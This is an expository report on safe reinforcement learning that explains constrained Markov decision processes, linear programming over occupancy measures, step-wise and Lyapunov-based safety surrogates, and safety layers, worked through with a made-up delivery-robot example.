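# Conservative constraints and linear programming for safe policy updates in reinforcement learning

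## How a learning agent is kept within a safety limit

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over time it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the safety cost, and a limit on how much of it the agent may accumulate. An agent can try anything in a simulator, but not on real equipment. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product, where some of the movements it might try would damage the arm or the plant, or hurt people working nearby. Such an agent has to keep improving while every intermediate version of it stays within the limit.

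### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The next state $s'$ then follows with probability $P(s'|s,a)$, which depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Every step yields a reward $r(s,a)$ and a safety cost $c(s,a)$, and the two expected totals are

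$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later steps count for less. For tasks that always end, such as a delivery trip, $\gamma$ can equal 1. The agent must maximize $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi)\le d$, and a policy that meets this limit is called feasible. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to show how the methods work.

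The limit applies to a whole run. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is often more natural than a rule about particular states and actions. The limit is also on the average across runs, so a policy that meets it can still cause an accident on any given run.

The value function $V_c^\pi(s)$ is the expected total safety cost from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$, and $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage $A_c^\pi(s,a)=Q_c^\pi(s,a)-V_c^\pi(s)$ is the expected extra safety cost of taking $a$ at $s$ instead of an action chosen by $\pi$. $V_r$, $Q_r$ and $A_r$ are defined the same way for the reward.

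In an example made up for this report, a delivery robot passes two junctions on every trip, and at each it can take a shortcut or stay on the main route. The first shortcut saves 4 minutes and the second saves 1 minute. Each shortcut has a 0.2 chance of a bump, the main route has no bumps, and a bump does not end the trip. The reward is minutes saved, the safety cost is 1 per bump, and the limit is $d=0.2$ expected bumps per trip.

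| Shortcuts taken | Minutes saved | Expected bumps | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| First only | 4 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Second only | 1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Both | 5 | 0.4 | No |

The robot could also randomize, taking the first shortcut with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. On average, it then saves $4p+q$ minutes and causes $0.2p+0.2q$ bumps. The limit requires $p+q\le 1$, so the saving is at most $4p+(1-p)=1+3p$, which is largest when $p=1$ and therefore $q=0$. The best feasible policy takes the first shortcut, skips the second and saves 4 minutes.

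Suppose the robot takes the first shortcut on half its trips. At that junction, it saves an average of 2 minutes and has an average of 0.1 bumps per trip. Relative to these averages, the shortcut has a reward advantage of 2 minutes and a cost advantage of 0.1 bumps.

Each shortcut saves time, so a planner that picks the best action for reward at each junction separately will take both and break the limit. Whether the second shortcut is acceptable depends on what the policy does at the first. Ordinary dynamic programming, which works backwards through the states and settles each one in turn, therefore doesn't solve a CMDP, as *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. The best policy for a CMDP may also have to randomize, whereas without a safety limit some deterministic policy is always optimal. If the limit were 0.3, the robot would do best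 to take the first shortcut always and the second on half its trips, for 4.5 minutes.

### Safe at the end of training and safe throughout

Training proceeds in updates. The agent runs its current policy $\pi_k$ for a while. The algorithm then uses the resulting data to estimate which actions did well and produces a new policy $\pi_{k+1}$, which the agent runs next. A robot that learns on the job runs every policy in this sequence. If only the last one is feasible, the guarantee protects the customers who receive the finished robot but not anything in its way during training.

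Many algorithms promise no more than that. A common design puts a price $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, on safety cost and trains the agent to maximize reward minus the priced cost. After each update the algorithm adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The price rises only when $J_c(\pi_k)$ is above $d$, which means that some policy has already broken the limit. Achiam and colleagues point out that this scheme guarantees feasibility only for the policy at convergence. They also watched it fail along the way. A simulated four-legged robot trained with such a multiplier kept roughly to its limit until, around iteration 350, it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could follow. In most of their tests the scheme did end with a policy that met the limit, so a report on the final policy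 alone would have missed the episode.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, use a measure that does catch it. Their cost regret adds up the violations over all $K$ training iterations, which for a single limit is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

The maximum with zero prevents cautious policies from offsetting violations in the cost regret. Suppose the delivery robot alternates for ten updates between taking no shortcuts and taking both. It averages 0.2 bumps per trip, which is exactly the limit, but five of the ten policies exceed the limit by 0.2 each, so the cost regret is 1.0.

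A method with zero cost regret must make sure that $J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d$ before the agent first runs $\pi_{k+1}$. How hard this is depends on how $J_c$ varies with the policy, and the choice of variables makes a large difference.

### Linear programs and occupancy measures

A linear program (LP) is the problem of choosing numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to maximize a weighted sum $\sum_i g_i x_i$ subject to linear equalities and inequalities. The permitted points form a region with flat sides, called a polytope when it is bounded, and the best value always occurs at one of its corners. The delivery problem is an LP in $p$ and $q$. Its region is a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where the savings are 0, 4 and 1 minutes. Standard solvers handle far larger programs reliably, so it is very useful to write a safety problem as an LP.

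For a general CMDP the variables that achieve this are visit counts. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected number of times, with later visits discounted, that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$:

$$x^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big].$$

Many papers multiply this by $1-\gamma$ so that the entries add up to 1, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) does. In a problem with a fixed number of steps and a separate count for each step, the entries are simply probabilities, the form that *DOPE* (2021) uses. Either way, every visit to $(s,a)$ brings the same expected reward and the same expected cost, so the totals are visits times the amount per visit:

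$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Both are linear in $x$. A table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy only if the visits flowing into each state match the visits flowing out, and this condition is linear too. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* states that the non-negative tables satisfying this condition are exactly the occupancy measures of policies, and that they form a polytope. A safety limit adds one more linear constraint to this polytope, and *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to prove that the safe occupancy measures also form a convex polytope. After the LP is solved, dividing the entries at each state by their sum recovers the policy, which is the extraction rule in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025).

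None of this works if the variables are the action probabilities themselves. In the delivery example the distinction is invisible, because the robot passes each junction exactly once whatever it does. Change the map so that the second junction lies on the first shortcut, and a robot that stays on the main route never reaches it. The robot now takes the second shortcut with probability $pq$, and the expected number of bumps is

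$$J_c=0.2\,p+0.2\,pq,$$

which contains a product of the two choices. Consider two policies on this map. One always takes the first shortcut and never the second ($p=1$, $q=0$). The other takes the first on half its trips and, once there, always takes the second ($p=0.5$, $q=1$). Each costs exactly 0.2 bumps, so both are feasible. Averaging their action probabilities junction by junction gives $p=0.75$, $q=0.5$, and this policy costs 0.225. Two safe policies have averaged to an unsafe one.

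Averaging the occupancy measures gives a different policy. The visits to the two shortcuts are $(1,0)$ under one policy and $(0.5,0.5)$ under the other, so the average is $(0.75,0.25)$, with cost $0.2\times 0.75+0.2\times 0.25=0.2$. The policy that produces these visits has $p=0.75$ and $q=1/3$. It takes the second shortcut less often than the junction-by-junction average does, because averaging visits accounts for how often the robot reaches the second junction under each policy.

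The same thing happens in any CMDP whose actions affect where the agent goes. Visits to $(s,a)$ equal visits to $s$ times $\pi(a|s)$, and the visits to $s$ also depend on the policy. Achiam and colleagues derive the vector of discounted state visits, up to their factor of $1-\gamma$, as $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states and $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$. Because the policy appears inside a matrix inverse, changing it at one state can alter the visits to every state that comes after it.

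In principle, linear programming (LP) can solve a finite CMDP with known transition probabilities. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* describes the LP as efficient for moderate numbers of states and actions but unsuited to direct use on large problems. Chow and colleagues say a main reason CMDPs had not caught on in reinforcement learning was that it was unclear how to extend the LP to an unknown model, or to large or continuous state spaces. Even the simple simulated humanoid robot in the experiments of Achiam and colleagues has a state made up of 102 real numbers, so nobody can list its states or give each state-action pair its own variable.

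### The cost of a policy that has never run

Without a model, an algorithm has to judge a proposed policy $\pi'$ from data that the agent gathered under the current policy $\pi$. An exact formula connects the two. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for reward, and it holds equally for safety cost:

$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x^{\pi'}(s,a)\,A_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

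This is the performance-difference identity. (With occupancy measures that add up to 1, a factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears in front.) The proof is short. Let the agent follow $\pi'$, and at each step compare what happens with what $\pi$ would have led one to expect. The discrepancy at step $t$ is

$$c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V_c^\pi(s_{t+1})-V_c^\pi(s_t),$$

and its expected value, given $s_t$ and $a_t$, is the advantage $A_c^\pi(s_t,a_t)$. Now add up the discounted discrepancies along the run. Each $V_c^\pi$ term cancels against the one from the next step, except for the very first, which leaves the total cost under $\pi'$ minus the expected cost under $\pi$ from the same starting state.

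The advantages on the right belong to the old policy, and the agent can estimate them from its own experience for the states and actions that experience covers. The action probabilities of $\pi'$ are also known, since the algorithm chooses them. But the old data do not record how often the agent will be in each state under $\pi'$.

In the changed map, suppose the current policy avoids both shortcuts and the proposed policy takes both. Under the current policy, each shortcut has a cost advantage of 0.2. The proposed policy visits both junctions once per trip, so the identity gives an increase of $0.2+0.2=0.4$ bumps, which brings the total to twice the limit. But the current policy has never visited the second junction, so the robot has no data from the place where half of the added cost arises.

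How often an agent visits each state can change greatly during training. When Kakade and Langford ran ordinary gradient ascent on a two-state problem, the probability of being in one state fell from 0.2 to as low as $10^{-7}$ as the policy improved at the other. Their concern was reward, and the shift caused a long plateau in learning. For safety, the concern is the opposite shift, in which an update sends the agent into states it used to avoid.

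Algorithm designers accept the identity as exact but look for a substitute. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) describes it as intractable for methods that learn from samples, because the samples would have to come from the policy the algorithm is still trying to find. *ACPO* (2023) describes the same obstacle for problems that average the cost over an endless run, where the new policy's trajectories are unavailable until after the update. The old data could be corrected statistically through off-policy evaluation, but Achiam and colleagues regard this as hard in its own right and design their method to avoid it.

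There are four main ways around the problem. Step-wise methods replace the limit on the whole run with limits on the action probabilities at each state, strict enough that any policy that meets them all also meets the original limit. Linear-programming methods work from a known or estimated model. Chow and colleagues divide the unused part of the limit into risk allowances. *DOPE* and *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) instead choose an occupancy measure under deliberately raised cost estimates. Trust-region methods, beginning with that of Achiam and colleagues, average the cost advantages over the states that the old policy visited and allow only a small change of policy, so the states visited should not change much. First-order methods follow gradients of an objective that counts safety cost against the agent, through a fixed penalty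 or an adjustable multiplier, and never solve a constrained subproblem exactly.

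## Limiting the risk of every single step

The simplest conservative method divides the limit equally among the steps. If no episode lasts more than $T$ steps, each step may add at most $d/T$ to the expected safety cost. The delivery robot passes two junctions under a limit of 0.2 bumps, so it may risk 0.1 bumps at each. Each shortcut causes 0.2 bumps on average, so the robot can take each one on half its trips, which saves $2+0.5=2.5$ minutes per trip on average.

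### An equal share for every step

The rule restricts the action probabilities at each state to the set

$$\mathcal{F}(s)=\Big\{\pi(\cdot|s):\ \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,c(s,a)\le \frac{d}{T}\Big\}.$$

Any policy that stays inside this set at every state is feasible. To see why, write $x^\pi(s)$ for the expected number of visits to state $s$. Then

$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_s x^\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,c(s,a)\ \le\ \frac{d}{T}\sum_s x^\pi(s)\ \le\ \frac{d}{T}\cdot T=d.$$

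The first inequality applies the rule at each state. The second holds because an episode of at most $T$ steps contains at most $T$ visits. Chow and colleagues give essentially this proof for costs that depend only on the state. Their version limits the expected cost of the next state, so they also assume that the starting state has zero cost. In a discounted problem with no final step, an allowance of $(1-\gamma)d$ also works, because the discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

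The proof uses only the sum of the visits, not the visits to any particular state. This is the main argument for the rule, because an algorithm can't determine the visits to each state from old data. In the changed map, the second junction lies on the first shortcut, so a robot that takes each shortcut with probability 0.5 now has $0.1+0.05=0.15$ expected bumps. The robot is still safe, and applying the rule didn't require calculating how often it reaches the second junction.

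With this rule, the algorithm doesn't need a feasible policy to start from. It also doesn't have to keep its updates small, because a policy that satisfies the rule is safe however different it is from the last one. Averaging two feasible policies state by state can break the limit, but if both satisfy the rule, so does their average. The protection also holds from the middle of an episode. With $k$ steps left, the expected remaining cost is at most $kd/T$, whatever state the agent is in.

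The rule also makes ordinary value iteration work again. Value iteration computes the best total reward obtainable from each state by repeatedly updating it from the values of the states that can follow. Under the step-wise rule, the update becomes

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)\in\mathcal{F}(s)}\ \sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big].$$

The update differs from the unconstrained version only in the set of action probabilities it maximizes over. That set depends only on the current state, so the planner can solve each state separately. In the delivery example, the best value at the second junction is $0.5\times 1=0.5$ minutes, and the best value at the first is $0.5\times 4+0.5=2.5$ minutes. Chow and colleagues show that the update is a contraction, meaning that each round brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so the estimates converge to a unique solution.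 Each maximization is a small linear program with one safety constraint, and it always has a solution that mixes at most two actions.

The guarantee holds only if $c(s,a)$, or a reliable upper bound on it, is available before the agent takes the action. This is much less information than a full model of the environment, but an agent that learns only from its own experience doesn't have it at the start.

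### From crowd limits to cost limits

Chow and colleagues credit the step-wise surrogate to *Convex synthesis of randomized policies for controlled Markov chains* (El Chamie, Yu and Açikmese, 2016). That paper concerns upper bounds on density, a slightly different kind of safety limit. *Decision-Making Policies for Heterogeneous Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues), whose five authors include the same three researchers, uses "safety" to mean upper bounds on the expected number of agents in each state.

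An earlier paper explains why such limits are hard to plan for. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, consider a group of autonomous vehicles that search a disaster area and must not enter certain regions too often. They bound the probability that a vehicle is in each state at each time. If $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the vector of these probabilities and $M_t$ the matrix of transition probabilities under the decisions at time $t$, then

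$$\mathbf{x}_t=M_{t-1}\cdots M_2M_1\,\mathbf{x}_1.$$

Each matrix is linear in the decisions at its own time, but the bound applies to the product of the matrices. Ordinary backward planning therefore fails, as it does for a limit on total cost. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe keep only the decision rules that respect the bound from every permitted distribution of vehicles. The set of allowed decisions is then the same at every permitted distribution, and their algorithm provides a computable lower bound on the total reward. The $d/T$ rule similarly handles a limit on total cost by imposing a condition strict enough to hold wherever the agent is, so the planner no longer needs to track the agent's location.

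### A recursion that rounds costs up to the limit

An older surrogate comes from *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998). The paper's example is a hungry donkey between two plates of food. While it eats from one plate, somebody may steal the other. The donkey must eat at least a critical amount to survive, and beyond that it wants to lose as few plates as possible. Gábor and colleagues cap the food score at the critical amount, so all policies that feed the donkey enough tie on food, and the number of stolen plates decides between them.

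Chow and colleagues restate the idea for a ceiling on cost, so that the minimum in the donkey problem becomes a maximum. They define a surrogate cost by

$$U^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\max\Big\{d,\ c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,U^\pi(s')\Big\},$$

with $U^\pi=0$ once the episode is over. The true expected cost $V_c^\pi$ obeys the same recursion without the maximum. Taking a maximum can only raise a number, so working backwards from the end of the episode gives $U^\pi(s)\ge V_c^\pi(s)$ at every state. If the surrogate cost at the start is at most $d$, the policy is therefore feasible. Chow and colleagues call this the super-martingale surrogate, after the term in probability theory for a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one.

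The planner then chooses a policy in two stages. It first finds the smallest surrogate cost $U^*(s)$ obtainable from each state, ignoring reward. If $U^*$ at the start exceeds $d$, the method returns no policy. Otherwise, the planner keeps only the actions that attain $U^*(s)$ at each state, and the second stage maximizes reward over those actions. Any combination of them has surrogate cost $U^*$, so every policy the second stage can produce is safe. The same set of actions can be used for any reward, but it is fixed without taking the reward into account.

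In the delivery example, both actions at the second junction have a surrogate cost of 0.2. The shortcut causes 0.2 bumps. The main route causes none, but the maximum raises its surrogate cost to 0.2. At the first junction, the main route has a surrogate cost of $0+0.2=0.2$ and the shortcut has $0.2+0.2=0.4$. The planner therefore rules out the first shortcut, permits the second and saves 1 minute. Randomizing doesn't help, because any nonzero probability of taking the first shortcut raises the average surrogate cost above 0.2.

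Because of the maximum, a safe future gets the same value as one that uses up the whole limit. An exact method would have to track how far the future cost is below $d$, which the recursion doesn't do. Suppose there is no discount and episodes end only on their last step. Then the agent can incur a safety cost only on the final step, because at every earlier step $U$ at the next state is already at least $d$.

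Gábor and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may lose the optimal solutions. In a 2004 revision note, they also thank Peter Geibel for finding a flaw in how the original version converted the constrained problem into an unconstrained one.

### Why the allowance goes to waste

All three policies below use the full limit of 0.2 bumps, so the differences in time saved come only from where they spend it.

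| Method | Chance of taking first shortcut | Chance of taking second shortcut | Expected bumps | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share per step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Max recursion | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Best feasible policy | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 |

Under equal shares, the robot uses 0.1 bumps of its allowance at the second junction to save half a minute. The same 0.1 bumps would save 2 minutes at the first junction, but unused allowance can't move between states. The max recursion puts the whole allowance at the end of the trip, where it saves the least time in this example. If the savings were swapped, with 4 minutes for the second shortcut and 1 for the first, the max recursion would find the best policy and equal shares would still save only 2.5 minutes. So neither surrogate is always better.

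Dividing the limit equally among steps becomes more restrictive as episodes get longer. If only one step in an episode of $T$ steps offers a risk worth taking, the agent can use just $1/T$ of the limit on it. $T$ is also the maximum episode length, so shorter episodes cannot use the whole limit. Chow and colleagues test their methods on a grid where a robot may cross obstacles 5 times on average and has at most 200 moves, so each move is allowed 0.025 crossings. A robot that arrives after 40 moves can have used at most 1 of its 5 crossings.

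Either surrogate can also fail to find any policy even when safe ones exist. If every route through the second junction carried 0.15 expected bumps and the first junction had a bump-free route, the total of 0.15 would be within the limit, but no action at the second junction would meet the allowance of 0.1. Chow and colleagues call this kind of conservativeness the main drawback of both surrogates, and in their grid-world tests it prevented most of the possible improvement.

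The proof does not require equal shares. A robot with an allowance of 0.2 at the first junction and 0 at the second would be just as safe and would save the full 4 minutes. But choosing this split requires knowing that the allowance is more useful at the first junction.

### Correcting one action at a time

Operators of some machines want a limit that holds at every step. A data centre, for example, has to stay below a certain temperature at all times, and running cool in the morning doesn't make up for overheating in the afternoon. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) consider limits that hold on average unsuitable for such cases. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, they require a measured quantity, such as temperature or distance to a wall, to stay within bounds in every state the agent visits.

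Their method adds a safety layer on top of the policy. The policy proposes an action $\mu(s)$, which is a vector of continuous controls, and the layer replaces it with the nearest action that it predicts to be safe. The prediction comes from a linear model of one step,

$$h(s')\approx h(s)+g(s)^\top a,$$

where $h$ is the measured quantity and a small neural network outputs the sensitivities $g(s)$. If $h$ must stay below $C$, the corrected action is

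$$a^*=\mu(s)-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{h(s)+g(s)^\top\mu(s)-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\Big\}.$$

The numerator is how far the proposed action would overshoot the bound. If there is no overshoot, $\lambda=0$ and the layer doesn't change the action. Otherwise it moves the action along $g(s)$, the direction that changes $h$ fastest, just far enough to meet the bound. Suppose a room is at 68 degrees with a ceiling of 70, each unit of heating adds 2 degrees, and the policy proposes 3 units. The predicted temperature is 74, so $\lambda=4/4=1$ and the layer cuts the heating by $\lambda g(s)=2$ units, to 1. With several bounds, the formula is exact only if at most one is active at a time. Dalal and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for an object avoiding walls, since usually only one wall is closest.

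They trained the linear model on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship, and then started reinforcement learning with the safety layer. They counted no violations across 10 runs of each task. The usual alternative, a penalty in the reward for going near a wall, led to many violations at all six margins they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because crashes kept ending the other agents' episodes early.

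These results depend on conditions that the tasks satisfied. The random episodes used to train the model ended whenever the object crossed a boundary, so the count of zero violations covers only the learning that followed. A real plant would need a backup controller during that first phase. Dalal and colleagues also set the bounds slightly inside the true walls, which gave the spaceship time to brake. The layer predicts only one step ahead, so it works when one or a few actions are enough to avoid danger. It can't prevent a violation that became unavoidable twenty steps earlier, and they restrict their claims to physical systems whose actions have fairly short-term effects.

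Chow and colleagues cite the safety layer as a way to handle the step-wise surrogate in reinforcement learning. If the layer keeps the expected cost of every action below $d/T$, the proof above applies, so the total expected cost stays below $d$. But dividing the budget equally among the steps is wasteful here too.

### Counting the cost already spent

An agent that has been careful so far should be able to take more risk later. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, make this possible by estimating past cost as well as future cost. A backward value function $B^\pi(s)$ is the expected cost the agent has accumulated by the time it arrives at $s$ under policy $\pi$. (Satija and colleagues include the cost of $s$ itself and subtract it again in the constraint, which comes to the same thing.)

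The backward function obeys a recursion over previous states instead of next ones:

$$B^\pi(s')=\mathbb{E}\big[B^\pi(s)+c(s,a)\ \big|\ \text{the agent has just arrived at } s'\big].$$

The agent can learn $B^\pi$ without using Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each previous state and action. Whenever it takes action $a$ and moves from $s$ to $s'$, it can shift its estimate of $B^\pi(s')$ towards $B^\pi(s)+c(s,a)$. Satija and colleagues prove that ordinary forward experience is enough to learn $B^\pi$, assuming that the agent's visits to states settle into a stable long-run pattern under any policy.

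The new policy $\pi'$ then maximizes expected reward at each state subject to

$$B^\pi(s)+\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\,Q_c^\pi(s,a)\le d.$$

Past cost plus expected future cost must stay within the limit. This constraint again gives a small linear program at each state, and Satija and colleagues adapt the safety layer to solve it for continuous actions. Unused allowance can now carry over from one junction to the next. If the robot always avoids the first shortcut, it arrives at the second junction with $B=0$ and the full 0.2 bumps available, but if it always takes that shortcut, it arrives with $B=0.2$ and nothing left.

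But both estimates describe the old policy, and the update changes the policy in every state at once. Suppose the robot currently takes no shortcuts. At the first junction, the past cost is 0 and the future cost of a shortcut is 0.2, so the constraint permits it. The numbers are the same at the second junction, so the constraint permits a shortcut there too. The updated robot takes both and has 0.4 expected bumps, twice the limit, because the constraint counts the same unused allowance at both junctions.

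Satija and colleagues therefore guarantee feasibility only for small updates. If $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step, the total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities must satisfy, at every state,

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi'(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|s)\big)\le\frac{d-J_c(\pi)}{2\,c_{\max}T^2}.$$

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, so with two actions it equals the absolute change in either action's probability. For a robot that takes no shortcuts, with a cost of 1 per bump and $T=2$, the bound is $0.2/8=0.025$. Each update can therefore raise the probability of a shortcut by at most 2.5 percentage points, and the permitted change shrinks as the robot approaches the limit. If the robot raises the probabilities of both shortcuts as fast as the bound allows, it needs 14 updates to use half of its allowance. It gradually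 approaches taking each shortcut half the time, which saves the same 2.5 minutes as equal shares.

The small step also does more to keep the policy safe than the backward values do. By the performance-difference identity, a change of this size can add at most $2\,c_{\max}T^2\cdot\mathrm{TV}$ to the expected cost, which is no more than the unused allowance. So any policy this close to a feasible one is feasible, whether or not it meets the backward constraint. Backward values are useful mainly as a guide for larger updates, where Satija and colleagues no longer guarantee that every policy stays within the limit. They also note that the final policy may be suboptimal and leave open by how much. To make large updates safe, an algorithm has to divide the unused allowance among the states before it changes the policy at any of them. Chow and colleagues do this by computing the shares from a baseline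 policy.

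## Setting a risk allowance for each state by linear programming

Dividing the limit equally among the steps doesn't use any safe policy the agent already has. Chow and colleagues start from such a policy, the baseline $\pi_B$, and measure how much of the limit it leaves unused. They divide this slack, $d-J_c(\pi_B)$, among the states as risk allowances, where $\varepsilon(s)$ is the expected safety cost that an update may add at state $s$. The baseline has to be feasible but doesn't have to be good at the task. It could be the policy with the lowest possible safety cost, and if that policy exceeds the limit, no policy is feasible.

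### A budget for the cost still to come

The method uses a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory. Engineers use such functions to prove that a physical system is stable. They find a quantity, such as energy, that the system can only lose, which shows that the system can't run away from its resting point. In the CMDP version, the quantity is a budget for the safety cost still to come. The Lyapunov function $L(s)$ is a non-negative number for each state, equal to zero once the episode is over, that satisfies

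$$L(s_0)\le d,\qquad \sum_a\pi_B(a|s)\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)L(s')\Big]\le L(s)\ \text{ for every } s,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. The left side of the second condition is the one-step cost backup of $L$ under the baseline. It adds the expected cost of the next step to the expected budget at the state that follows, and the budget at $s$ has to cover both. The baseline's own cost value function $V_c^{\pi_B}$ meets both conditions, so every feasible baseline has at least one Lyapunov function.

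Now take any other policy $\pi$ whose one-step cost backup of $L$ also stays at or below $L(s)$ at every state. This policy is feasible too. At each step $t$ it satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c(s_t,a_t)+L(s_{t+1})\ \big|\ s_t\big]\le L(s_t).$$

Take expectations and add these inequalities over a whole episode. The terms $L(s_1)$, $L(s_2)$ and so on appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

$$J_c(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[L(s_T)]\le L(s_0)\le d.$$

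Every episode ends within $T$ steps, so $L(s_T)=0$ and $J_c(\pi)\le d$. The same argument works from any other state, so $V_c^\pi(s)\le L(s)$ for every $s$. As with equal shares, the bound holds even if $\pi$ is far from the old policy, and it doesn't require knowing how often $\pi$ visits each state.

### Turning allowances into a budget

If $L$ were just $V_c^{\pi_B}$, an update could never make the agent's behaviour at any state riskier than the baseline's. Chow and colleagues make room for extra risk by adding the allowances to the baseline's costs:

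$$L(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\Big[\sum_t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\varepsilon(s_t)\big)\ \Big|\ \text{the agent starts at } s\Big].$$

This is an ordinary value function with a modified cost. A planner with a model can compute it by solving one set of linear equations, and a learning agent can estimate it from runs of the baseline.

By its definition, $L(s)$ equals $\varepsilon(s)$ plus the baseline's one-step backup of $L$. The allowances are never negative, so the second Lyapunov condition always holds. The first depends on $n(s)$, the expected number of visits that the baseline makes to $s$ in an episode:

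$$L(s_0)=J_c(\pi_B)+\sum_s n(s)\,\varepsilon(s).$$

So $L(s_0)\le d$ exactly when $\sum_s n(s)\varepsilon(s)\le d-J_c(\pi_B)$. The visit counts come from the matrix $(I-P_{\pi_B})^{-1}$, restricted to states where the episode is still running. In *Safe Dynamic Programming*, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021) call this matrix the occupation operator. They apply it to different vectors to compute a policy's expected total cost and its probability of entering a forbidden state. Here we apply it to $c$ and to $\varepsilon$.

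The condition on a new policy also becomes simpler. Let

$$Q_L(s,a)=c(s,a)+\varepsilon(s)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)L(s').$$

Subtracting the baseline's backup from both sides of the condition on $\pi$ gives

$$\sum_a\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)\big)\,Q_L(s,a)\le\varepsilon(s).$$

The $\varepsilon(s)$ inside $Q_L$ is the same for every action, so it cancels in the sum.

The counts $n(s)$ describe the baseline, although the new policy may visit quite different states. The method is still safe because $Q_L$ includes the allowances at later states. In the changed map, the second junction lies on the first shortcut, so a baseline that takes no shortcuts passes only the first junction. Giving both junctions an allowance of 0.2 bumps then uses exactly the available slack, because the baseline never visits the second junction.

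At the second junction, the robot may now take the shortcut every time. At the first, the shortcut causes 0.2 bumps and leads to a junction with another 0.2 of allowance, so its $Q_L$ is 0.4 higher than the main route's. The robot may therefore take it on only half its trips. The new policy causes $0.1+0.1=0.2$ bumps, exactly the limit. If the constraint had used the baseline's plain cost $Q_c$, the difference at the first junction would have been only 0.2, and the robot could have taken both shortcuts on every trip, causing 0.4 bumps.

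### The first linear program

Chow and colleagues choose the allowances by solving

$$\max_{\varepsilon\ge 0}\ \sum_s\varepsilon(s)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_s n(s)\,\varepsilon(s)\le d-J_c(\pi_B).$$

They expect larger allowances to permit more policies and so make it more likely that an optimal policy is permitted. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) adapts the method to continuous actions. It repeats the linear program and also describes this benefit as a hope.

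Apart from the requirement that allowances be non-negative, the program has a single constraint, so it can be solved by hand. One unit of slack buys $1/n(s)$ units of allowance at state $s$. The cheapest place to buy is the least-visited state, $\underline{s}$, and an optimal solution spends everything there:

$$\varepsilon(\underline{s})=\frac{d-J_c(\pi_B)}{n(\underline{s})},\qquad \varepsilon(s)=0\ \text{ at every other state}.$$

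This is an odd way to allocate the slack. Suppose the slack is 0.2 and the baseline visits three states 1, 0.5 and 0.01 times per episode. Using all the slack at one state allows an allowance of 0.2 at the first, 0.4 at the second or 20 at the third. The program's solution is the allowance of 20 at the third state, which leaves nothing for the other two. If no action at the third state can add more than 1 to the expected cost, most of that allowance is useless. If the baseline never visits some state, an allowance there uses no slack, so it can grow without limit and the program has no finite solution.

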